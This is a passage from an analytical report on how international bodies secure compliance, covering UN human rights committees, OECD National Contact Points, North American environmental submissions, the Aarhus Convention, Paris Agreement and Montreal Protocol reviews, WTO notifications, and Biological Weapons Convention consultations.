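The committees have the least success with financial compensation, although states obey regional courts' orders to pay more readily than any other kind of order. OpenGlobalRights suggests the reason is that the committees rarely name an amount. An official who wants to comply then has to decide how much compensation the violation warrants and persuade a finance ministry to pay. This explanation is plausible, but the courts' orders are also binding, which may make it easier for the ministry to release the money.

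Argentina carried out a much more detailed list of measures. In 2011 the Human Rights Committee found that Argentine officials had violated a young woman's rights after she was sexually assaulted. It asked the government to fulfil a settlement the government had already negotiated with her. About a year later, Argentina reported that it had paid her $53,000, granted her a pension for life and a scholarship, arranged a house for her family and penalised the doctor who had failed to examine her properly. The government knew exactly what to do, but it had agreed to do it before the committee ruled, so the case is poor evidence of how a precise request would affect an unwilling government.

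National courts can give these findings the legal force they lack. In 2003 a man in Spain killed his daughter during a visit that the authorities had allowed, although her mother, Ángela González Carreño, had repeatedly reported his violence. The UN committee on discrimination against women found in 2014 that Spain had violated the mother's rights and recommended compensation, but the government did not pay. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court held that the state had to give effect to the committee's finding and awarded her €600,000. By contrast, Sri Lanka's Supreme Court refused in 2006 to reopen the conviction of Nallaratnam Singarasa, whose trial the Human Rights Committee had found unfair. It held that the president had lacked the power to accept the complaint procedure.

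#### Which states comply

OpenGlobalRights reports that states with a competent and independent public administration carry out individual remedies more often and faster. Compliance becomes considerably more likely where campaigners are also free to press the government. The best performers include Switzerland, Finland, Uruguay, Panama, Sierra Leone and Namibia, so wealth is not essential. These results support the managerial school's view that many failures come from weak administration.

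Differences between the cases may explain some of the pattern. Many complaints against Switzerland, for example, concern a planned deportation, and the government can comply by letting one person stay. Releasing a political opponent or prosecuting police officers for torture may be far harder for a government.

The compliance rate also leaves out early settlements. If a government cancels a deportation while the complaint is pending, the committee usually closes the case without finding a violation.

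### National Contact Points for multinational companies

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published guidelines for multinational companies since 1976. They cover subjects including human rights, labour, the environment and bribery. Companies have no legal duty to follow them, but each of the 52 governments that support the guidelines must run an office called a National Contact Point. Since 2000, these offices have accepted complaints about companies.

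A contact point first decides whether a complaint merits examination. If so, it offers to mediate, though the company may refuse. It then publishes a statement that describes any agreement or makes recommendations. OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* notes that some contact points also decide whether the company breached the guidelines.

OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, compares its figures for 2018 with the OECD's in *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019). Contact points concluded 34 cases that year, 11 of which reached mediation and four of which ended in some kind of agreement. The OECD reported a success rate of 36 per cent, based on the 11 mediated cases, but the rate for all 34 cases is 12 per cent. OECD Watch counted two cases in which a campaign group's complaint led to a remedy. The counts of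 four agreements and two remedies can both be right, because an agreement may only promise a better policy in future, which does nothing for people the company has already harmed, and because OECD Watch's count leaves out complaints filed by unions.

The later numbers are also small. Six complaints concluded in 2019 produced an agreement and some form of remedy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Barriers to accessing remedy continue in OECD National Contact Point system* (2020). In 2020 contact points concluded 14 complaints from communities and campaign groups. They rejected five at the first stage, and only one reached agreement, according to OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2020* (2021). By 2024 they were accepting the great majority of such complaints, but they helped produce only three agreements. With so few cases, a change from one year to the next is weak evidence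 of whether the procedure is improving.

In 2024 one more company and its critics reached an agreement outside the formal process. The complaint may have led the company to negotiate, or the two sides may have settled anyway. The official total is three, so crediting the contact point with this agreement would change it noticeably.

#### Pressure on companies

Contact points sometimes put more pressure on companies. In 2015 Canada's contact point announced that the Canadian government would stop helping China Gold, a Vancouver company, with business abroad after it refused to discuss a complaint about its mine in Tibet. Companies that want diplomatic support or export finance have some reason to avoid this penalty, but most governments do not impose it routinely.

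Continued pressure can work too. In 2018 Australia's contact point criticised ANZ, an Australian bank, over a loan to a Cambodian sugar company accused of taking villagers' land. The bank paid nothing, and anyone assessing the case then would have recorded a failure. But the villagers' representatives kept campaigning, and in 2020, after further talks, ANZ agreed to give the families the gross profit it had made on the loan.

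A contact point belongs to a government, which may not want to embarrass a large employer. According to the OECD, 81 per cent of contact points involved more than one part of government in 2025. That may reduce one ministry's influence, but it does not make the contact points independent.

OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) concludes that many complaints have contributed to remedies and changed business practices, but that voluntary standards are not enough. OECD Watch campaigns for binding laws, so its conclusion is predictable, but its criticism is consistent with the OECD's own figures for 2018, when 30 of the 34 concluded cases ended without an agreement.

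### Environmental submissions in North America

Since 1994, anyone in Canada, Mexico or the United States has been able to file a complaint that one of the three governments is failing to enforce its environmental laws effectively. The procedure began under the environmental side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement and continues under the USMCA. People who file do not have to prove an effect on trade, the requirement that defeated the American case against Guatemala.

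The Commission for Environmental Cooperation, which the three governments created, runs the procedure. Its secretariat checks whether the submission qualifies, may ask the government for a response, then decides whether to recommend a factual record. The Council, made up of the three countries' top environmental officials, must approve the recommendation by at least two votes. The secretariat then investigates and writes the record, which covers the facts and the law but contains no conclusion about whether the government broke its promise and no recommendation about what it should do next.

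By the end of 2025, the secretariat had received 117 submissions and published 30 factual records, according to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Annual Report 2025*. Sixty-six of the submissions were about Mexico, 34 about Canada, 15 about the United States, and two about both Canada and the United States. Most of the people who complained about Mexico were Mexican, so its large share does not mean that its competitors used the procedure against it.

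#### Governments as gatekeepers

The most thorough assessment is *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* (2023), which the Environmental Law Institute, an American research organisation, wrote for the Commission for Environmental Cooperation. It covers the period to 2021, by which time the Council had voted on 36 recommendations for a factual record and rejected seven. The Council was much stricter with submissions filed between 2007 and 2018, rejecting five of ten recommendations.

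The Council has also approved records that leave out most of the complaint. In 2001 it responded to several submissions alleging widespread failures of enforcement by telling the secretariat to examine only two examples of harm to migratory birds, one logging road, two of many mines and the water quality of two streams. A government can more easily explain neglect at one site as a matter of priorities than the same neglect across a whole industry. In a later case about endangered species in Canada, the Council limited the inquiry to six of the scores of species in the complaint, and the complainant withdrew.

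The accused government customarily drafts the resolution that the Council votes on. Some officials told the Environmental Law Institute that the limits were justified as a way to stop the secretariat from exceeding its authority. Former Commission officials, academics and complainants thought the limits had severely damaged the procedure.

Delay has a similar effect. The USMCA sets deadlines for most steps but none for the Council's decision. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *SEM compliance tracker* shows that the Council took 617 days to approve a record on loggerhead turtles, 815 days for one on the vaquita, a small Mexican porpoise, and 957 days for one on the North Atlantic right whale. The secretariat published the vaquita record in August 2025, four years after the complaint, when fewer than ten vaquitas were left.

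In July 2026, seven more recommendations were waiting for a decision. One concerned the Tren Maya, a railway through the forests of south-eastern Mexico. That recommendation had been before the Council since April 2023, according to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation's presentation *Submissions on Enforcement Matters*. Trains began running in December 2023.

#### What changed after a submission

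The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* web page lists several successes. In one, Mexican authorities ordered the closure of a limestone quarry at Sumidero Canyon National Park in 2019, eight years after the submission. In another, the Mexican and American governments joined local groups to clean up an abandoned lead smelter where the owner had left about 6,000 tonnes of slag. The cleanup ended roughly ten years after the complaint. Delays this long make it hard to separate the effect of a factual record from the effects of local protest, new officials and court cases.

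Some complaints achieve their purpose before any record exists. A company abandoned a project near the Coronado Islands, off Mexico's Pacific coast, while a submission was pending. An American complainant had failed to obtain information about sewer regulation, but received a detailed legal explanation from the US Environmental Protection Agency because the secretariat asked for a response.

The Environmental Law Institute found too little evidence to conclude that the procedure had consistently improved enforcement. It also asked complainants to rate, from one to five, whether the procedure had promoted enforcement. The average was 3.06 for submissions filed before 2012 and 1.75 for later ones. Only 13 people or organisations replied, covering 24 submissions, so the fall is suggestive at best, though it coincides with the period when the Council was rejecting half of the recommendations.

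Better evidence would require somebody to check what happened after each record. The Commission's public advisory committee proposed such checks in 2008, but the Council said they went beyond the agreement. Since 2014 the three governments have given one another updates, mostly in private. A resident who helped start a case therefore cannot learn from the procedure what the government did about it.

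Critics cited in GNHRE's *Reflections on the Commission for Environmental Cooperation’s Citizen Submission Process* add that the duty may discourage strict laws. A government that passes an ambitious law can face complaints about failing to enforce it, which it would avoid by not passing the law. Obligations that governments set for themselves commonly have this weakness, but the consequences of this procedure are so mild that legislators probably have little reason to worry.

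People still use the procedure, and they filed 11 submissions between January and early November 2026, more than in any earlier year. Many submitters may want publicity or an official answer more than a factual record.

### The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee

The Aarhus Convention, which came into force in 2001, gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court over environmental matters. Its parties are mostly European and Central Asian states, plus the EU. Any member of the public can complain to its Compliance Committee, whose members serve as independent experts. The committee sends its findings to the Meeting of the Parties, which normally takes place every few years and can endorse them, issue a caution or suspend a party's special rights.

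For twenty years, the parties adopted all compliance decisions by consensus. Endorsement by consensus gives the committee's findings more political weight, because the accused government has joined the others in accepting them, but it also gives that government a chance to obstruct them.

#### Findings against the European Union

In 2008 ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, complained that campaign groups had too little access to the EU's courts, and the committee eventually agreed. In 2017 the EU became the first party to persuade the others to postpone a decision on the committee's findings. But EU governments then formally asked the European Commission how to respond to the findings, and in October 2021 the EU changed its law so that campaign groups and some members of the public could challenge many more of its decisions.

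This is stronger evidence of influence than in most of the North American cases, because the governments named the committee's findings as the reason for considering a change. The change still took 13 years. ClientEarth and its allies also lobbied for it throughout, so the committee did not achieve it alone.

The same month, the EU again had the parties postpone a finding, this one on the public's inability to challenge EU approval of state subsidies. Norway and Switzerland severely criticised the EU, according to ClientEarth's *EU and Belarus politics overshadow Aarhus meeting of the parties*, which argues that such delays undermine the consensus on which the procedure depends. ClientEarth has a stake in the committee's authority, but its concern is reasonable, because smaller parties have less reason to accept unwelcome findings if the largest one can postpone them.

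#### The suspension of Belarus

The committee had examined Belarus's treatment of environmental activists since 2014. In August 2021 Belarus dissolved Ecohome, one of its oldest environmental groups and a complainant in cases before the committee. The committee found the dissolution to be a further act of persecution. Belarus refused to restore the group, and the parties held the first formal vote on a compliance decision in the convention's history, as a Council of the EU note records.

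Stop Persecution's *Belarus should stop persecuting environmental activists, UNECE countries insist* reports that Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan supported Belarus, while Moldova abstained. The decision still passed. According to Motolko Help's *Aarhus Convention*, it gave Belarus until 1 December 2021 to take steps to restore Ecohome's registration and provided for suspension from 1 February 2022 if it did not.

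After Belarus missed the deadline, it lost the right to sit on the convention's governing bureau, chair its bodies or host its meetings, but it kept its vote, according to DeSmog's *Belarus Chastised for Persecuting Environmental Defenders* (2021). Few governments would reverse a crackdown on their opponents to regain those privileges. Belarus instead left the convention in October 2022, and UN human rights experts condemned the decision, according to UN News' *Belarus*. Ecohome remained dissolved, and Belarusians could not complain to the committee about violations after the withdrawal.

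The parties did make one lasting change at the 2021 meeting when they created a special rapporteur people can turn to if a government or company harasses them for using their rights under the convention. The rapporteur can intervene while an activist is still in danger, whereas the committee may need years to reach a finding.

### What helps a finding to work

A specific remedy helps most when a government is willing to act but unsure what to do. The UN committees' trouble with compensation fits this explanation. The order to Belarus was also specific, naming an organisation, an action and a date, and Belarus ignored it. In North America, factual records contain no recommendations for officials to follow or ignore. This spares governments embarrassment but leaves campaigners without a clear demand to repeat.

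Domestic pressure seems to matter more. A Spanish court awarded money on the basis of a recommendation, and lobbying in Brussels kept attention on an Aarhus finding until the law changed. None of the four bodies has anything like the customs suspension in the rapid response mechanism, so they depend on people who can use a finding in court, in parliament or in the press. Such people are easiest to find where governments already tolerate them. Their presence may therefore explain both the good compliance and the government's general respect for rights, and the published correlations cannot fully separate the two.

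Repeated follow-up gives those people more time. ANZ paid two years after the contact point's statement, and the EU amended its law four years after it first blocked the Aarhus findings. A procedure that closed its file when it published its findings would have recorded neither result. But complainants who persist for years often have strong cases or good lawyers, so persistence may matter less than these examples suggest.

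Foster and Voigt (2024) argue in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* that treaty committees are often quicker, cheaper and more cooperative than international courts, although they need more follow-up. The claim about cost is convincing, since a resident can file a complaint without paying for an arbitration. The speed advantage is harder to see, since a right whale case took four years and an Aarhus complaint took 13. Committees save time mainly when the accused government wants the problem solved.

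Government control over the procedure also matters. UN committees can publish their views without any government's permission. The North American secretariat needs the Council's permission to investigate, and the accused country has one of the Council's three votes. Letting the public complain makes cases more likely to begin, but governments can remove much of that benefit by voting against an investigation.

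Governments may also accept fewer complaint procedures if the procedures become more effective. Among states that tend to comply with UN committees' views, those that have received more adverse views are less likely to accept another committee's complaint procedure. There is no such pattern among states that tend to ignore the views. This is a correlation, but it makes sense, because only a government that expects to comply has to consider what compliance would require. When the United Kingdom accepted complaints under the women's rights convention in 2004, it called the decision an "experiment". It later said that it would have to consider the results before accepting complaints under other treaties.

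## Regular reports and peer review

A review starts on a fixed date, so it does not need a complainant, who may be afraid to come forward. Its usual weakness is the evidence, because the government under review writes the report that the reviewers examine.

### The Paris Agreement

#### What governments must submit

Most of the binding duties in the Paris Agreement require parties to submit documents. Every five years, each party must submit a new national target, called a nationally determined contribution. Every two years, it must submit a transparency report with an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its target. The least developed countries and small island states may choose when to submit these reports. Each party must also answer other governments' questions about its progress. None of these duties requires a party to meet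 its target, although the International Court of Justice called for a serious effort in its 2025 opinion.

Even the duty to submit a target is vague in places. The agreement requires "successive" contributions, but members of its compliance committee disagree about what that means, according to the UN climate secretariat's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (UNFCCC, 2025). Some think each new target must have a later end date than the last one. Others think a government could keep the same end date and improve the target in another way.

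#### How the reviews work

The review of a transparency report has two stages. First, a team of experts compares the report with the agreed reporting rules. They check, for example, whether the inventory covers the required gases and industries, whether its methods are suitable, and whether the government has explained how it measures progress. They then recommend improvements and identify where a developing country needs help. They are not allowed to judge whether the country's target or policies are adequate. In the second stage, other governments send written questions and then discuss the answers with the country at a meeting.

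The experts can find a missing industry or an unsuitable formula, but they do not measure emissions. Most inventories multiply the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an estimate of the emissions per unit, so an inventory can follow the accepted method and still be wrong. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez and colleagues (2018) estimated from ground and aircraft measurements that methane emissions were about 60 per cent above the official American figure. They thought the official method probably missed leaks from equipment that was not working normally.

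The reviews also take time. By November 2026, parties had submitted 140 first transparency reports and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026). The second round of reports was due on 31 December.

#### What the Article 15 committee may do

Article 15 of the agreement creates a committee of 12 experts to promote compliance. UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* requires it to open a case when a party has not submitted a target or a mandatory report, or has not taken part in the questioning by other governments. A party can also refer its own difficulties to the committee. Other governments and members of the public cannot file complaints.

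Once it has opened a case, the committee can discuss the problem with the government, help it approach sources of money and expertise, or recommend an action plan. It can also issue a finding of fact, for example that a country has not submitted a target. It cannot enforce obligations, settle disputes or impose penalties. If its members cannot agree, three-quarters of those voting can decide, so a single member cannot block a finding.

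In these automatic cases, the committee is not allowed to examine the content of a target or report. If a country submitted a plan under which its emissions would double, the committee would still have to treat the country as having met its duty to submit one.

The committee can look further into a transparency report only if the review reveals "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules and the government consents. In July 2026, the committee had 43 completed reviews before it and was still discussing how to decide which inconsistencies met that standard, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

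#### How many countries met the deadlines

The latest targets were due on 10 February 2025. Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, found that 13 of 195 parties had published theirs on time. The committee's figures imply that 18 had, perhaps because the two counts treated different documents as new targets. Governments did much better with the first transparency reports, due at the end of 2024. Judging by the committee's figures, about 72 of the 120 parties with a firm deadline met it.

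The table shows how many parties had still not submitted these documents at later dates. The totals fell by one after the United States left the agreement in January 2026.

| Date | No new target | Mandatory transparency report missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 171 of 195 | 37 of 120 |
| July 2025 | 163 of 195 | 33 of 120 |
| October 2025 | 130 of 195 | 28 of 120 |
| March 2026 | 55 of 194 | 15 of 119 |
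| July 2026 | 45 of 194 | 14 of 119 |
| November 2026 | 27 of 194 | No comparable figure |

C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, reports that the committee found 208 parties in breach in 2025 and that roughly 59 cases remained in August 2026. The agreement has never had 208 parties, so the first figure must count cases, with some countries appearing twice. The committee's letters are only one possible cause of this large fall. The number of missing targets fell fastest between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the annual climate summit in Brazil, where a government without a target risked embarrassment. Many governments had probably always intended to submit late.

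Governments that replied to the committee blamed shortages of money, data and trained staff, as well as slow approval procedures, political instability and armed conflict. These explanations fit the managerial school's account of non-compliance, although a government that was unwilling to submit a target would also have reason to give them.

Others did not reply at all. In July 2026, the committee was still waiting to hear from 12 parties after several reminders, and its members disagreed about whether to name them. In September they decided to name those that still had not replied, and the next annual report identified the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which cites Climate Home News. The prospect of being named may have persuaded some of the other nine to respond. The committee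 also invited the three countries to a meeting in early 2027 to discuss their difficulties, but naming them is the strongest measure it has yet taken against parties that do not reply.

Better submission rates have not made the targets adequate. The plans of 154 countries would cut global emissions by about 6 per cent from 2019 levels by 2035, while limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026). Governments could have responded jointly to this gap when they met in Türkiye in November 2026. But the talks ended without agreement on a draft decision urging countries with missing targets to submit them, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

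### The Montreal Protocol

#### From a framework to precise controls

The treaties that protect the ozone layer began with a very weak obligation. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required its parties to take "appropriate measures" and cooperate on research, but did not limit any chemical. It was a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and creates regular meetings where governments can negotiate more demanding agreements, called protocols.

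The first protocol followed in Montreal in 1987, after British scientists had reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. It required industrial countries to halve their consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

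The protocol made limits easier to tighten. If the parties could not reach consensus, they could adjust the schedule by a two-thirds vote for any chemical the protocol already covered. The new schedule bound every party without further ratification, so one reluctant government could not keep the old limit.

The controls were also easy to express in numbers. The protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, and each party reports these quantities every year. The secretariat can compare the result with the country's limit without having to decide whether a measure was "appropriate".

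Two other features gave governments a reason to join and to report. In 1990, parties began to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol and agreed to create a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the extra cost of compliance in developing countries. A developing country that failed to report its starting figures could lose the status that entitled it to money from the fund and to later deadlines.

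The 1992 climate convention shows that a framework does not reliably lead to effective controls. Its first protocol, signed in Kyoto in 1997, set numerical limits on industrial countries' emissions, but the United States never ratified it and developing countries had no limits. In the Paris Agreement, governments returned to setting their own targets. Ozone was an easier problem because relatively few companies made CFCs, and they soon developed affordable substitutes. Victor's warning about shallow commitments applies here too, because a demanding rule became easier to keep as substitutes got cheaper.

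#### How the non-compliance procedure dealt with Russia

Under the protocol's non-compliance procedure, a party can report another party or itself, and the secretariat can raise a problem it finds in the data. A committee of ten parties then looks for a solution and makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all parties. That meeting can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend rights under the protocol, including those on trade and funding.

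Russia became the procedure's first major test. In 1995 it announced that it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline and asked for more time. Its economy had collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, and its factories lacked the money to change their products. The committee treated the request as an admission that Russia expected not to comply, although Russia had not meant to start the procedure.

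At their meeting in December 1995, the parties supported international funding for Russia but attached conditions. Russia had to provide more information about its plans and report its progress. It could continue to export CFCs only to some former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the trade limits, but the other parties adopted the decision.

Russia did not qualify for the protocol's own fund, so most of the money came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. The Facility considered the committee's findings before releasing the money. Foreign governments also paid, through the World Bank, to close the factories that made the chemicals. Russia ended production in December 2000, almost five years late.

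This case offers some support to both the managerial school and the enforcement school. Russia lacked money and received it, as managerial writers would recommend. But the money depended on reporting, and the trade limits reduced what Russia could earn by continuing production. Closing the factories probably mattered most, because it made restarting production expensive. The case is less useful as evidence about reporting alone, since Russia announced the problem itself. Smugglers also brought Russian CFCs into Western markets in the 1990s, and official figures missed some of that trade.

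#### How scientists found new CFC-11 emissions

In 2018, the protocol's reporting system turned out to have missed a much larger problem. By 2010, governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical that manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators still contained large quantities that would leak for decades, but total emissions should have declined gradually.

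Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and elsewhere regularly measure CFC-11 in air from remote places. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that its concentration had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the preceding decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take about 5,000, or 25 per cent.

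The decline could have slowed because somebody was making CFC-11 again, because winds had changed how the gas moved through the atmosphere, or because builders were destroying more old foam. Montzka and colleagues tested the last two explanations with atmospheric models and found that they could account for only part of the change. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was new production that no government had reported.

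In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. The companies said they used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. These interviews could not establish how much of the global increase came from China.

Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which recorded sharp peaks when polluted air arrived from the mainland. By combining these peaks with weather models, the researchers traced the increase mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Many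 regions had no station close enough to detect their emissions, so the rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries.

China's government inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal production sites and promised better monitoring. The quantities it reported finding were tiny compared with emissions of thousands of tonnes a year. But global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, according to atmospheric measurements in a second study by Montzka and colleagues, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021). A companion study by Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, which accounted for a large share of the global fall.

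The timing strongly suggests that exposure led to enforcement, since emissions had stayed high for years and fell soon after the reports. The parties never formally found China in breach, but it had other reasons to act. Its own law banned the production, other governments were questioning China at the protocol's meetings, and it was receiving international money to phase out other chemicals. It is impossible to say which of these mattered most.

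The national reports could not have exposed the factories making CFC-11 illegally. Illegal producers do not declare their output, so a government can report zero in good faith, and the secretariat will find that the figure matches the limit. Scientists could check the figure against atmospheric measurements only because CFC-11 has no significant natural source and stays in the air for about fifty years. Even then, the public did not learn that emissions had increased until about five years after the increase began.

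### Reports and questions in the World Trade Organization

#### Missing notifications

WTO members have an ongoing duty to send notifications about matters such as subsidies, farm support, import licences and new product standards. Other governments can then question a policy before it causes a dispute.

About a quarter of members failed to notify their subsidies in 1995, and by the late 2010s the share was around half. By then, members had also failed to submit roughly a third of the farm support reports due since 1995. Some of these members are small and have few subsidies to report. Others have an obvious reason not to report, since a full report helps competitors find programmes that they could challenge. To reduce this fear, the subsidies agreement provides that notifying a programme does not count as admitting that it is illegal.

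WTO members are much better at notifying product standards than subsidies. In recent years they have notified about 4,000 new or changed technical rules annually. An unannounced rule is difficult to hide because exporters notice when a customs officer stops their goods for breaking it. A subsidy is easier to miss because it may be only a line in a provincial budget.

A member can also report measures that another government has left out, which trade officials call a counter-notification. In 2011 the United States counter-notified about 200 Chinese subsidy programmes and 50 Indian ones. China first notified subsidies by its provincial and local governments in 2016, almost 15 years after it joined the WTO. American pressure may have contributed, but China's notification came five years after the American one.

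India's farm support shows the value of offering governments something in return for reporting. In 2018, the United States calculated that India's support for rice was more than 70 per cent of the crop's value, while WTO rules allowed 10 per cent. India used a different method and rejected the figure, but two years later it reported that its support had exceeded the limit, at about 11.5 per cent by its own calculation. India benefited from reporting this because WTO members had agreed in 2013 not to bring certain disputes over a developing country's public food stocks if it admitted exceeding the limit and kept its notifications up to date. The arrangement produced an official admission, but it did not require India to reduce its support, and the two governments still disagreed about the amount.

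#### The Trade Policy Review Mechanism

The WTO also reviews each member's trade policy as a whole. It reviews the four largest traders every three years, the next 16 every five, and most others every seven. The government writes a statement, and the WTO's secretariat writes a separate and usually much longer report. Other members then send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting.

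The secretariat uses published laws, statistics and its own research, so its review can describe a subsidy that the government never reported. But the secretariat checks facts with the government and does not rule on whether a policy is legal.

Governments deliberately limited the mechanism, which under its founding text is not "intended to serve as a basis for the enforcement of specific obligations" or for dispute settlement. This probably makes officials more willing to answer questions, since their answers are not supposed to become the basis of a case, but it also lets a government give the same evasive answer at every review without consequence. There is little direct evidence that the reviews change policies, partly because they cover so many policies at once that it is hard to trace a later reform to a particular question.

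#### Questions in committees

More specific questions go to the WTO's technical committees. Suppose a government drafts a rule that will require new labels on imported food within three months. It notifies the WTO of the draft and normally allows 60 days for comments. An exporting country may reply that its companies need a year. If it is not satisfied with the answer, it can raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee, where other governments may support it, and raise the matter again at later meetings.

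By the late 2010s, governments had raised more than 400 concerns in the WTO's committee on food safety and animal and plant health, and had reported a little under half as fully or partly resolved. The true share may be higher, because a government whose problem disappears has little reason to tell the committee. But some of the solutions may have come from private talks or a change of mind in the importing country.

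Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström (2013), in *In the Shadow of the DSU*, studied concerns from 1995 to 2011 about these rules and other product standards, and found that only a small share later became formal disputes. This does not show that discussion solved the rest, because an exporter may have given up or the trade at stake may have been too small to justify a case. But the committees do deal with many problems that would never reach a panel. They can also do so while a rule is still a draft, when officials can change it without admitting a breach.

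The study's title refers to the WTO's dispute settlement rules and suggests another explanation, that governments compromise because they might otherwise face a case. If so, the committees should have become less effective after the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in 2019. Governments have kept raising many concerns since then, so they evidently still find the discussions useful. But the number of concerns does not show whether the answers have become less satisfactory.

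### When a review leads to correction

A review is most likely to detect a breach when the duty is specific enough to check and there is evidence from a source other than the government. In the CFC-11 case, the legal limit was practically zero and atmospheric measurements provided that evidence. Exporters provide similar outside evidence in the WTO's committees. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement have detailed rules for judging a country's emissions inventory but no power to judge its target, so better emissions measurements would improve only the review of inventories.

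After a problem is detected, the government must still decide whether to change its conduct. Embarrassment or technical advice may be enough when correction costs little, as is often the case with a draft labelling rule. A more expensive correction usually requires something the other parties can give or withhold, such as the funding for Russia's factories.

The Kyoto Protocol had stricter rules than the Paris Agreement. In April 2008, the enforcement branch of its compliance committee found that Greece lacked an adequate system for calculating its emissions. Greece lost the right to take part in the protocol's emissions trading, then improved the system and regained the right that November. The duty was specific, outside experts had examined the system, and Greece could recover a benefit through administrative work within its means.

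Canada faced a much larger penalty because its emissions were far above its Kyoto limit. It would have lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would leave the protocol, and the penalty was never applied. Leaving had few consequences for Canada, because the penalty applied only to countries that accepted another limit. A country that left the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, would have faced restrictions on trading the controlled chemicals with almost every other country.

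## Inspections and accusations in arms control

Scientists exposed the illegal CFC-11 factories with evidence that no government had supplied. Some arms control treaties go further by allowing foreign inspectors into weapons plants and missile bases. These treaties also usually impose demanding duties, such as a ban on a whole type of weapon, so they show what a procedure adds when the obligation is already strong.

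A state that breaks an arms control ban may escape the consequences because nobody detects the breach, because other governments suspect it but decide not to accuse the state formally, or because they accuse the state and then do nothing. Inspectors mainly help to detect breaches.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The wording covers every germ weapon, including those not yet invented. But a laboratory growing anthrax to test a vaccine looks much like one growing it for a bomb, so someone has to establish what the work is for.

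The convention provides no inspectors. A government that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council (Dorn and Scott, 2000, *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*).

The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the convention's first two decades. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had no right to visit the laboratory, and they learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

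Critics blamed the Security Council for failing to act, but Dorn and Scott point out that the Soviet Union could have vetoed any penalty. Better evidence would therefore have embarrassed the Soviet government without exposing it to UN sanctions.

In the 1990s, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would put commercial and defence secrets at risk and would rarely catch a cheat, who could destroy a culture in hours and grow a new one later. This was a reasonable objection to relying on visits to detect weapons, but visits can also help an innocent government clear itself, and two later disputes were harder to settle without them.

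#### Cuba's complaint in 1997

Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft that crossed the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke to make his plane visible to a Cuban airliner. In August 1997, the parties held the first formal consultative meeting under the convention. Both governments presented their evidence, and other states sent written comments.

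Most of those states saw no link between the flight and the insects. But the British diplomat who chaired the meeting reported in December that no definite conclusion was possible, because the subject was technically complex and time had passed. Nobody had sampled the aircraft or the fields soon after the flight. Cuba got a hearing, but the procedure neither proved its accusation nor formally cleared the United States.

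#### Russia's complaint in 2022

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories studied diseases for public health. The UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no such programme.

Russia requested a consultative meeting, which took place in Geneva in late August and September. Most governments that spoke on the substance rejected Russia's claim. The meeting could adopt conclusions only by consensus, which required Russia's agreement, and it ended without a finding.

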